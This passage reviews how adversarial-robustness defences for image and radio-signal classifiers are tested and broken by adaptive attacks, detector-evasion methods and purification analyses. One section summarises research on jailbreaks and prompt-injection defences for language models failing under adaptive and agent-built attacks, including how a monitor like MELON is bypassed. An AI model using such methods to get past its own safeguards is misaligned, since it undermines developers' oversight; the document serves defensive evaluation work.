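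In 2017 hardly any designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, and by 2018 about a third did. Tramèr and colleagues later report that almost all of the thirteen defences they studied had been through some adaptive test, which is a little generous because their own account names three that hadn't. Most of the designers had tried to test properly, but a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

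The following results are for CIFAR-10 photographs. Every row uses the same perturbation limit except the ensemble diversity row, where the limit is about a third as large.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
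| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | Blends the input with other images | About 57% | 44% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Scores the input with one network per class | 55% | 37% |

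The last three defences kept a fair amount of accuracy, but probably because of adversarial training. The network used with Mixup inference keeps 42.5% accuracy without any mixing, so the mixing adds almost nothing. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which keeps more than 40% accuracy on the same network design.

### k-Winners-Take-All, from 50% to 0.16%

The first row of the table shows how an attack develops. In an ordinary network, each layer typically passes on all its positive values, but a k-Winners-Take-All layer passes on only the k largest and sets the others to zero. If k is 2 and the values are 5, 3 and 2.9, the next layer receives 5, 3 and 0. A slight change to the image might raise the last value to 3.1, and the next layer would then receive 5, 0 and 3.1. The designers wanted these abrupt switches because they make the gradients useless to an attacker.

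The defence's designers reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the tests used only 20 to 40 steps, with no repeated attempts. For a black-box test, the designers computed perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network and called this the strongest attack of its kind. Such an attack is often weak, because two networks with the same design can work quite differently inside if they start training from different random weights. Nobody had tried a black-box attack that queries the defended network itself.

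Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss rose and fell with no clear trend, and the attack seemed to succeed only by luck. They then moved an image gradually in one random direction and plotted how far the correct label's score was above the next highest. This gap stayed almost flat between two sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient at any point describes only the flat stretch around it, so it can't be used to predict where the next jump leads.

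The new attack solved this by averaging the gradient over a wider region. At each step, it calculated gradients for 20,000 copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and moved in the average direction. Averaging largely cancels out the jumps and leaves the overall slope. This closely resembles EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

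That comes to two million gradient calculations per image, which helps explain why a routine test would miss it. But a defence offers little protection if an attacker can overcome it by running a computer for longer.

### What the attacks had in common

Tramèr and colleagues draw six themes from their attacks, along with a general preference for simplicity. Two of the themes are to use a consistent loss and to attack the full defence, including any processing before the classifier. One defence compressed images of handwritten digits before classifying them, and its designers claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker could alter 55 pixels. But they had computed their perturbations against the classifier without the compression. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the gradient calculation, an attacker typically needed to alter about 15 pixels, the same as for an undefended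 network.

A third theme is to identify the parts of a defence that matter and attack those. A "generative" classifier in the study used three networks and scored each label by adding up four terms, only one of which differed much between labels. Attacking that term alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%. This approach can conflict with attacking the full defence, so a tester usually has to try both.

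Changing the attack's objective also helps. One defence turned each image into a list of numbers and chose the class whose reference point was nearest. Its scores were close to 0 for the chosen class and about −200 for the rest, which saturated the usual loss. Dividing the scores by a large constant reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced the usual loss with an objective that moved the image's numbers directly towards each wrong class's reference point, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

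The fifth theme, using different methods to maximise the loss, matters most for radio. The designers of the ensemble that fell from 48% to 0% had tested it with BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum. Tramèr and colleagues point out that these attacks are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. The same goes for FGSM, BIM and PGD in radio, so testing a defence with all three is closer to running one test than three.

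Adversarial training can only teach a network to resist the attacks used in training. ME-Net deletes pixels at random, but its designers trained it with an attack that did not account for this randomness at each step. Averaging gradients over 40 random choices of deleted pixels gave a stronger attack, which the network had not been trained to withstand.

### AutoAttack

Since so many evaluations fail because of badly chosen settings, Croce and Hein designed a suite that leaves the tester almost nothing to choose. AutoAttack is the fixed set of four attacks that they ran on more than 50 image classifiers. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. One of these uses the ordinary loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which for a correctly classified input is

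DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. Raising the DLR to zero brings the top two scores level, and the label is then about to change. The division deals with saturation. If the scores are 110, 0 and −10, the DLR is −110/120, or about −0.92. If a designer divides every score by 20, they become 5.5, 0 and −0.5, and the DLR is still −0.92. A defence can therefore no longer hide its gradients just by having very large scores.

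The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of maximising a loss within a fixed limit. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps each change that makes the scores worse. An input counts as correctly classified only if the model still labels it correctly under each of the four attacks. Radio testers would have to rethink Square Attack, since a patch of an image has no obvious counterpart in a list of I/Q samples.

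AutoAttack would have caught many of the mistakes described so far, but it isn't an adaptive attack. It targets the model's output scores, so it makes no attempt to avoid a separate detector. If a receiver rounds its samples, the suite's three gradient-based attacks can't make progress, which leaves only Square Attack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

Ordinary attacks are sometimes enough to expose a weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled commercial AI systems using plain PGD computed on public models. But when a defence passes a minimum test, the tester still doesn't know how it would hold up against an attack designed for it.

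### Checking whether the attack worked properly

The 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes a checklist for designers who test their own defences. The steps include stating exactly what the attacker wants, knows and can change, trying adaptive attacks, and publishing the code and trained model so that others can attack the defence too. The guide also recommends plotting accuracy against perturbation size. Accuracy should fall to zero or to the level of guessing. The defence with the rounding errors would have failed this check. Its designers drew the graph, but they took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking and overlooked that it never reached zero.

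A checklist depends on the judgement of the person using it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, therefore proposed six problems that a program can look for in the record of an attack:

- The gradients are zero or missing.
- The model's output changes erratically around the input, as it did with k-Winners-Take-All.
- The attack found a damaging perturbation at some step but carried on and returned a harmless one.
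- The loss was still rising when the attack stopped.
- The perturbation fools the model it was computed on, but not the defended model.
- The attack fails even without a perturbation limit.

The tester can use BPDA if the gradients are missing, and more steps should help if the loss was still rising. The third problem is a programming oversight that makes a defence look better than it is. Tramèr and colleagues avoided it in their attack on the error-correcting codes by accepting a success at any step. Combined with five restarts and a separate attack for each wrong label, this cut accuracy from just under 20% to under 5%.

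An adaptive attack should also do clearly more damage than an oblivious one. The designers of Mixup inference reported very similar results for the two on an adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the "adaptive" attack didn't suit the defence. It ran PGD several times and averaged the final perturbations, even though none of the runs had succeeded. Averaging the gradients at every step worked much better.

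### The same mistake with language models

Researchers who defend language models, the systems behind chatbots, have recently repeated much of this history. They worry about jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Many test their defences on a fixed list of known attack texts.

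Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 of these defences. For each, they picked the method they thought most likely to work: gradients, reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model rewrites promising attacks. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. Most of the 12 were originally reported to stop almost every attack, but against the new attacks, most failed more than 90% of the time. One defence let through 2% of the attacks on a standard list and 96% of those Nasr and colleagues designed.

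They also measured how much it helps an attacker to know the defence. MELON runs a language model a second time with a different request, to check whether it is following hidden instructions. An automated search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the success rate rose to 95%.

Google DeepMind came to the same view while defending its Gemini model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that many defences did well on a fixed set of attacks but failed after small changes to the attacks. The company now continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and planned versions of Gemini.

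In radio as in text, a fixed set of attacks can badly mislead a designer, whether the set is a list of texts or three gradient methods with their usual settings. The percentages themselves don't apply to radio, though. Text is made of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it smoothly by following a gradient. People are still very good at attacking text, whereas nobody could write a damaging radio perturbation by hand. On a selection of defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time.

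### Can a machine do it?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". None of their attacks would have beaten all thirteen defences, and each needed someone to work out what was going wrong. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) divide the attacker's job into inventing new controls, such as a way of altering an input that a particular defence won't detect, and then finding the best setting for each. They automated the second part for black-box attacks with reinforcement learning, but thought the first still couldn't be automated.

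*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the claim by having AI agents try to break image defences using the defences' code. An agent here is a language model that can write and run programs. The benchmark contains 51 defences as researchers released them and 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half its original value.

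Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages, which show where agents fail. The best agent in their first tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences to run properly, obtained gradients from 22, made FGSM work on 13, and broke 11 with PGD. Awkward or outdated code caused many of the failures. But when a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never managed the step that makes an attack adaptive, which is finding the right fix for those gradients.

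A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. A newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences. A group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching exercises. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's agents may well do better.

Newer evidence comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised white-box attack algorithms more effective than over 30 existing methods, although the agents did much worse when they had no earlier methods to build on. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses an automated adaptive attack to test ten defences against prompt injection. Five of them had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attack got through four of those five.

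So the 2020 claim is too strong. Machines can now build an entire adaptive attack against some defences, and they have begun to invent methods as well as tune them. But an automated attack may still fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, tried AutoDojo's attack with a different language model and found that it did hardly better than the original fixed attacks. The paper left this result out of its robustness tests, reasoning that such a weak attack couldn't show much about a defence. Radio researchers could also use agents to test defences, since the 2025 agent cost less than four dollars per defence to run, but they shouldn't treat a failed attack as strong evidence of robustness.

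### What a defender can fairly claim

Designers reasonably complain that no amount of testing will ever be enough if a defence has to survive every future attack. However many attacks it survives, someone may later invent a better one, and a critic can always ask for one more test.

Nasr and colleagues accept that experiments can't prove a defence robust, so they ask only that the designer try as hard as possible to break it and fail. The designer also has to say which attacker the claim covers, and critics should keep to that description, as Tramèr and colleagues did. For example, a radio designer might claim that a classifier keeps 60% accuracy at an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of −10 dB against an attacker who knows the whole receiver. An attack at a PNR of 0 dB wouldn't refute that claim, but one that cut accuracy to 20% within the stated limits would, even if its method was invented after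 the designer published.

Some of the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues left a defence with some of its accuracy, so they had to judge whether they had attacked it hard enough. They had reduced the accuracy of the last defence in the table from 55% to 37% and believed that little more was possible. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and their attack was simple enough that a hidden error was unlikely. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

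Designers can also assume a reasonable limit on the attacker's computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. That standard suits an attacker who can prepare a perturbation in advance. An attacker who must compute a new perturbation for each radio signal while it is being sent has far less time. A designer may fairly include that time limit in the claim, provided the tests give the attacker everything else the claim allows.

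## Do detectors of adversarial radio signals hold when the attacker targets the detector?

When a detector is in place, an attacker must change the label without raising an alarm. This can make a real attack harder, but it can also make a weak test look convincing, because an attack program that balances the two goals badly will fail even when a perturbation that achieves both exists.

AiTViT, the vision transformer that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a good example because they included the detector in their attacks.

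### A transformer with an alarm

AiTViT is a transformer, a neural network that treats its input as a sequence of pieces. It cuts the I/Q samples into short patches and turns each patch into a list of 128 numbers. It then adds two more lists, called tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the signal. Four layers then each update every list with a weighted mix of all the lists. The weights, known as attention, depend on how well the lists match.

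By the last layer, the classification token has collected information from the whole signal, and the network converts this token into scores for 11 modulations. Ordinary vision transformers classify in the same way. The adversarial indicator token is new, and two small extra layers use it to classify the signal as "benign" or "attacked". One network therefore both identifies the modulation and detects attacks, and it processes 1,000 signals in 0.21 seconds, the same time as a transformer without the extra token.

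Zhang and colleagues start from a normally trained network and then train it on clean signals together with PGD-perturbed versions, using larger perturbations at higher SNRs. The training loss is

loss = 0.1 · loss₁ + 0.9 · loss₂

where loss₁ is low when the network gives both versions of a signal their correct modulation, and loss₂ is low when it calls the clean version benign and the perturbed version attacked. The design thus combines adversarial training with a detector, and the weights put most of the emphasis on the detector.

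To explain why AiTViT works, Zhang and colleagues mapped its attention weights back onto the signal. Under PGD, an adversarially trained transformer without the token gave high weights to about 165 input values on average, while AiTViT gave them to about 38. They take this as a sign that AiTViT concentrates on the most useful features. That may be true, but the comparison only covers the attacks they ran, and a different attack might well redirect the attention.

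### What the figures count

The main test used 1,000 signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, plus a perturbed version of each. With PGD at a PNR of 0 dB, AiTViT missed 32% of the attacked signals, while the four other systems missed almost all of them. With FGM at the same PNR, AiTViT missed almost none and the others missed 58–73%. With PGD at a PNR of −10 dB, AiTViT was about 10 percentage points more accurate than an adversarially trained transformer and 26 points more accurate than neural rejection, an older detector. On a second dataset, with a fading channel and bursts of noise, its miss rate under PGD was as low as 13%.

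The accuracy figure pools all 2,000 signals, half of them attacked, and counts an attacked signal as correct if the network labels it correctly or flags it. If two defences do equally well on clean signals, a 10-point gap in pooled accuracy means a 20-point gap on attacked ones. Pooling can also make a bad detector look good. A detector that flags every signal scores 50%, because every attacked signal counts as correct and every clean one as wrong. A classifier with no detector scores only 37.5% if it labels 75% of clean signals correctly and is fooled by every attack. Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how many clean signals AiTViT flags.

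Detecting an attack also does not identify the signal's modulation. The miss rate evidently counts only attacked signals that are both undetected and mislabelled, since AiTViT detected 89% of the FGM attacks at 0 dB and still had a miss rate near zero. With PGD at 0 dB, it detected 68% and missed 32%, which accounts for all the attacked signals, so hardly any got past the detector with the correct label. The enemy transmitter in the battlefield example wants to hide its modulation, and with this attack it would have succeeded almost every time. Zhang and colleagues note that an eavesdropper who knows about the attack can stop trying to decode the signal or switch to a classifier based on statistics. This is useful, but less so than identifying the modulation.

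### The attack on AiTViT

The attacks on AiTViT add two gradients at each step. One raises the classifier's loss for the correct modulation, and the other raises the detector's loss for the label "attacked", which makes detection less likely. PGD and BIM stop only when the classifier is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the signal. This is a much better test than an attack that ignores the detector. PGD also did far more damage than FGM, as expected when the gradients are useful.

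Still, 32% is only a lower bound on the true miss rate. At each step, PGD moved by a fixed 0.001 times the gradient. For a received vector of length 1, the perturbation limit at a PNR of 0 dB is about 0.30, so the attack would need about 300 steps to reach it with a gradient of length 1, and more where the loss is flatter. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many steps they allowed. Each run started from the unperturbed signal, and they report no restarts, black-box check or radio transmission.

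Their PGD also scaled every perturbation to the full permitted length, so that each result matched an exact PNR. A real attacker can use less power if that helps avoid detection. This could matter because the detection rate under FGM rose from 85% to 89% when the perturbation's power rose tenfold.

The paper's description of the attack contains two inconsistencies. In the text, the detector's loss for PGD and BIM uses the label "benign", but in the pseudo-code it uses "attacked". Raising the loss for "benign" would push signals towards an alarm and make the attack much weaker. The pseudo-code agrees with the stopping rule and is probably correct, but only the program could confirm this. The pseudo-code also computes PGD's gradient at the original signal in every round. Taken literally, this would give the same perturbation as FGM. The results for the two attacks are very different, so the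 program must have recalculated the gradient, and the printed line is presumably a mistake.

### Why adding two gradients can fail

Suppose a signal has two numbers, and the classifier's gradient is (1, 0), so only raising the first number helps change the label. The detector's gradient is (−6, 8), so the quickest way to avoid an alarm is to lower the first number and raise the second. The two gradients add up to (−5, 8).

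Now suppose the classifier gives a wrong label whenever the first number is above 0.50, and the attack has already raised it to 0.52. A step of 0.01 times the sum lowers it to 0.47, which restores the correct label. The attack may keep moving the number back and forth across 0.50, or it may settle on a signal that easily avoids the alarm but still gets the correct label.

The remedy is to remove the part of the detector's gradient that conflicts with the classifier's. If **c** is the classifier's gradient and **d** the detector's, the new step is

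**d** − (**d** · **c** / ‖**c**‖²) **c** = (−6, 8) − (−6)(1, 0) = (0, 8)

The first number stays at 0.52, so the label stays wrong, while the second number moves in the direction that quiets the detector.

Giving the classifier a weight of 7 would also work at this point, making the sum (1, 8). But a few steps later the gradients will be different, and 7 may be too much or too little. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, use the term "perturbation waste" for what results when the attack uses up its limit on fooling one part by a wide margin while the other part still works. They warn that in the worst case no single weight suits the whole attack.

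Bryniarski and colleagues propose two ways to avoid this. Selective PGD follows only the classifier's gradient until the label is wrong, then only the detector's, and switches back if the correct label returns. Orthogonal PGD also switches this way, but removes the conflicting part of each step, as in the example. They tried these attacks on four image detectors that nobody had yet broken. They set each detector to flag 5% of clean images, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the image a specific wrong label, chosen at random, and the detector did not flag it.

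| Image detector | What it looks for | Success in the original tests | Orthogonal PGD | Selective PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Signs of a weakness planted in the classifier | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual activity inside the classifier | At most 13% | 37% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement between two classifiers | At most 9% | 93% | 91% |
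| Steganalysis | Unusual patterns in neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | Not run |

When Bryniarski and colleagues tripled the perturbation limit, orthogonal PGD succeeded every time against all four detectors. The steganalysis result is a less direct test than the others because they rebuilt that detector in a simplified form. Orthogonal PGD did much worse than selective PGD against Dense Layer Analysis, so a tester should run both. They also advise against using their method blindly on new defences.

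The paper's description of orthogonal PGD is a safer guide for programming it than the formula, which, read in the usual notation, projects onto the wrong gradient. In the example, the formula would give (−6.36, 8.48), which is even worse than the sum. The same formula appears in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which proposes training detectors against attackers who target them.

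Zhang and colleagues did not report either attack on AiTViT. No published attack of this kind on AiTViT is known, though one may exist. The example shows that a summed attack can fail to find a perturbation that works, but it doesn't show how often this happened with AiTViT.

### A radio detector that failed a second test

Much of the same team had already used a switching attack on someone else's detector. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2022) re-tested an earlier defence by Sahay, Love and Brinton in *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*. The earlier defence combined adversarial training with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal signals should reconstruct an abnormal one badly, so the receiver raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is above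 a threshold.

The original designers computed their perturbations against the classifier alone. Zhang and colleagues included the detector in the attack. PGD followed the classifier's gradient while the classifier was right, and the autoencoder's gradient when the label was wrong but the detector still flagged the signal. It stopped when it had fooled both or run out of steps. This is essentially selective PGD.

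They report an accuracy of 10% for the autoencoder-based detector under this attack. They had set its threshold to reject 10% of clean signals, so it apparently flagged attacked signals no more often than clean ones. They don't say which PNR the figure refers to. They also had an interest in a poor result because they were presenting a rival defence, though anyone with the model can check whether the perturbations work.

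The most obvious next test would be to run the switching attack on AiTViT. The attack would need few changes because AiTViT's alarm also has a usable gradient.

### Neural rejection and the hybrid defence

Neural rejection, one of the defences that AiTViT outperformed, uses the features from a classifier's last layers to decide whether to reject a signal. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2021) found that the difference between a clean signal and its attacked version grows as the two pass through VT-CNN2, while random noise of the same size has no such effect. They therefore fed the last layer's features to a support vector machine, a classifier that scores a signal by its similarity to stored training examples. The receiver rejects a signal if no modulation scores above a threshold, which they set to reject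 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise label correctly.

Their improved version trains the network to be less confident by adding random noise to the signals and softening the labels, so that 100% QPSK becomes about 91% QPSK and 0.9% for each of the other ten modulations. The attack was FGM, computed through both the network and the support vector machine. An attack succeeded only if the label was wrong and the score was high enough to avoid rejection. The table gives the share of attacked signals that each system labelled correctly or rejected, at an SNR of 10 dB.

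| Modulation | Undefended, PNR −10 dB | Neural rejection, PNR −10 dB | Undefended, PNR 0 dB | Neural rejection, PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-SSB (analogue voice) | 16% | 98% | 0.1% | 59% |
| 8PSK | 1% | 54% | 0% | 6% |
| QPSK | 2% | 31% | 0% | 2% |
| BPSK (two phases) | 64% | 66% | 0.2% | 7% |
| PAM4 (four amplitudes) | 86% | 83% | 37% | 46% |

At −10 dB the defence helps a lot with some modulations but not at all with PAM4. At 0 dB it barely helps with the three phase-shift schemes, even though FGM takes only one step for each wrong label it tries. A single average would hide these differences.

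The hybrid defence in the 2022 paper adds a form of adversarial training that sets a separate perturbation limit for each training signal. Zhang and colleagues tested it with PGD, a better choice than FGM. The attack lowers the score of the correct modulation relative to the highest wrong one, and stops when a wrong modulation scores highest and the defence does not reject the signal, or when the scores stop changing. At a PNR of −10 dB, the hybrid defence was about 12 points more accurate than the improved neural rejection.

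Both defences could have vanishing gradients. The support vector machine measures similarity as exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between a signal's features and those of a stored example. With the hybrid defence's γ of 0.01, a distance of 40 gives a similarity of about one in nine million. At such distances the scores are almost flat, so PGD has little gradient to follow, and an attack set to stop when the scores stop changing could end there. The system also rejects signals in this flat region. An attacker could avoid the problem by moving the network's features directly towards those of a clean signal with another modulation. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar attack on the image classifier that compared each image with a reference point for every class.

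### Conformal Shield

Not every recent radio detector has been tested against attacks that target the detector. In *Conformal Shield*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) assume a strong attacker who has stolen the classifier's parameters, but they compute their FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks against the classifier alone, without trying to evade the detector.

Their method is based on conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of one. For each possible modulation, it compares how badly that label fits the new signal with how badly the correct labels fitted signals left out of training. It includes the label in the set if the correct labels fitted enough of those signals at least as badly. The set should contain the correct modulation at least 90% of the time, but this guarantee assumes that new signals resemble the ones left out of training, and attacked signals may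 not.

Wen and colleagues expect an attack to spread the classifier's confidence over several labels and so enlarge the set. At an SNR of 16 dB, the sets grew clearly under PGD and Carlini-Wagner as the perturbation's power rose. With FGSM, or with weak perturbations, set size alone did not indicate an attack well, so they added a measure that combines results over a longer stretch of signal. This measure changed noticeably even when the perturbation had only 1% of the signal's power.

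These results show that three standard attacks leave traces. They don't include a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, so the method is hard to compare with other detectors. An obvious adaptive attack would continue after the label changes until the classifier is very confident in the wrong modulation. The set might then contain only that label and look normal. The attacker would have to do this along the whole stretch of signal to avoid the second measure as well.

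### Ten detectors in 2017

Image researchers faced the same problem years earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated each one with attacks designed for it.

Two of the ten detectors resemble AiTViT. One, by Gong and colleagues, was a separate network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. It caught 98% of oblivious attacks on handwritten digits. For the adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into a single classifier with an additional label, "adversarial". They set this label's score to the highest ordinary score multiplied by one plus the detector's output, so it was the highest score whenever the detector flagged an image. An attack that gave a chosen wrong label the highest score therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. It succeeded every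 time, and the average length of the perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.31. The same construction would be a sensible alternative to the sum for AiTViT.

The other detector, by Metzen and colleagues, read the classifier's inner layers, much as the indicator token does. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from a stronger attack that ignored the detector, but it also flagged 28% of clean images. The adaptive attack defeated it completely, using perturbations about a third larger than those of the attack that ignored it.

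A third detector shows how much the choice of loss matters. It ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, on the theory that an attacked image would get inconsistent answers. Carlini and Wagner's usual merged loss failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They then used a loss that made many randomised copies of the network agree on the wrong label, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed perturbations five times as long as on the undefended network, but people couldn't see them. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken.

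They also found a detector that relied on a quirk of its dataset. The border pixels of the handwritten digits are almost always black, and the detector worked by picking up the slight changes that ordinary attacks made to them. It failed on CIFAR-10, where this difference is absent.

A radio detector could make a similar mistake with RML2016.10a, since O'Shea and West scaled every example to the same energy. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, a perturbation at right angles to the signal vector raises the energy by about 9%, so a detector might learn to recognise attacks partly by this increase. There's no evidence that AiTViT does this. A tester could check by scaling each attacked signal back to its original energy.

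AiTViT might resist attacks better than the 2017 detectors because its designers trained the detector and classifier together and recomputed the perturbations as the network changed. The results for the 2017 detectors are a reason to test AiTViT against stronger attacks, but they don't show that it would fail.

### A check on claims that look too good

Readers can also judge a detector's results without inventing a new attack. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to perturbations of length ε could be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations of length ε/2 and never rejects an input.

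The classifier would search everything within ε/2 of the received signal for a signal that the detector accepts, and report that signal's label. If the attacker moved the clean signal by no more than ε/2, the clean signal is within the search area, so the search will find something as long as the detector accepts clean signals. Whatever it finds is within ε of the clean signal, where a robust detector accepts only correctly labelled signals, so the reported label is right. The search would take far too long to run, but the argument shows that a claim to detect attacks of size up to ε implies that a classifier robust to attacks of size up to ε/2 exists.

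When Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built. More likely, the tests had overestimated the detectors.

Radio testers can do the same calculation. Halving a perturbation's length cuts its power to a quarter, which lowers the PNR by about 6 dB. If AiTViT's true miss rate at 0 dB were 32%, a classifier, possibly a very slow one, would have to exist that correctly labels up to 68% of attacked signals at −6 dB without rejecting any. The exact share depends on how many clean signals AiTViT accepts and labels correctly. If the best adversarially trained classifiers fall far short of that share at −6 dB, the true miss rate is probably well above 32%.

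## Do defences that clean or transform the signal hold when the whole receiver is attacked?

A detector can flag a signal that has been tampered with, but it doesn't identify the modulation. Defences that clean the signal aim to recover the modulation by passing the signal through a preprocessor and then an ordinary classifier. Image researchers call this adversarial purification.

A receiver that passes a signal **x** through a preprocessor D and then a classifier C outputs C(D(**x**)). An oblivious attacker computes the perturbation against C alone, and the perturbation may do little harm once D has altered it. A strict white-box attacker would compute the perturbation against D and C together.

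### A denoiser trained on clean signals

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a preprocessor based on JiT ("Just image Transformers"), an image generator trained to predict a clean picture directly from a noisy one. The preprocessor is a small transformer that cuts a signal of 1,024 I/Q samples into 64 pieces and outputs a cleaned signal of the same length.

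It learns only from unattacked signals. For each training example, the program mixes a clean signal **x** with random noise **n**:

**x**ₜ = t · **x** + (1 − t) · **n**

At t = 1 the mixture is the clean signal, and at t = 0 it is pure noise. The network receives **x**ₜ and t and produces an estimate **x̂** of the clean signal. The training method, flow matching, looks at how fast the mixture changes as t increases. This "velocity" is **x** − **n**, which equals (**x** − **x**ₜ)/(1 − t). Putting **x̂** in place of **x** gives the network's predicted velocity, and the loss is the squared difference between the two, which simplifies to

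loss = ‖**x̂** − **x**‖² / (1 − t)²

An error of a given size therefore counts 25 times as much at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.5, so training puts a lot of weight on signals with little noise.

In use, the receiver passes each signal through the network once, without adding noise. It also gives the network a fixed denoising start time, t, which represents the expected noise level. A low start time makes the network remove more, including detail that the classifier needs.

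Liu and colleagues tested the denoiser on the 24 modulations of RadioML 2018.01A at an SNR of 10 dB. They used a start time of 0.850 and compared the result with a classifier adversarially trained on PGD. Under PGD, they report a relative improvement of at least 20.58% in robust accuracy. At a perturbation limit of 0.100 per number, the denoiser kept 42.3% accuracy, which implies about 35% or lower for adversarial training. Where the relative improvement was smallest, the gap works out to 6 or 7 percentage points.

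### What the results suggest about the attacks

The table below shows some of the paper's results as percentages of signals correctly classified. The first five rows use either no attack or a limit of 0.100. MIM is BIM with momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients. DeepFool has no fixed limit and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

| Attack | Start time 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
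|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.69 | 53.50 | 70.00 | 80.39 |
| PGD | 38.97 | 44.97 | 42.30 | 37.89 |
| BIM | 40.03 | 44.67 | 40.27 | 34.47 |
| MIM | 39.40 | 39.23 | 34.60 | 29.50 |
| AutoAttack | 32.33 | 41.00 | 46.73 | 49.30 |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 34.22 | 50.46 | 60.12 | 71.50 |

At a start time of 0.700, the receiver was slightly more accurate under PGD, BIM and MIM than with no attack. A well-run attack on the whole receiver can't raise accuracy on the same signals, because the attacker can always choose to send no perturbation. But if the attack targets only the classifier and the denoiser removes most of the perturbation, what remains may help the classifier about as often as it hurts, so accuracy can rise.

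However, chance may explain these results. Nearly all the PGD figures in the full table are whole multiples of 1/3,000, but more than half of the clean ones are not. This suggests that Liu and colleagues ran PGD on 3,000 signals and measured clean accuracy on a different set. With 3,000 signals, a figure near 38% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so chance could easily produce PGD's excess of 1.3 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for BIM's excess of 2.3 points, but still a possible one.

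The gap between AutoAttack and MIM is much too large for that. At 0.850, AutoAttack left 46.73% of signals correctly classified and MIM left 34.60%. AutoAttack pools the results of four attacks, so in a direct attack on the whole receiver it should normally do at least as much damage as MIM. MIM's greater damage makes more sense if the attacks ignored the denoiser. Each perturbation would then have been made for the bare classifier but used on the whole receiver. MIM's designers added momentum to make perturbations carry over between networks, and Liu and colleagues describe its perturbations as "highly transferable".

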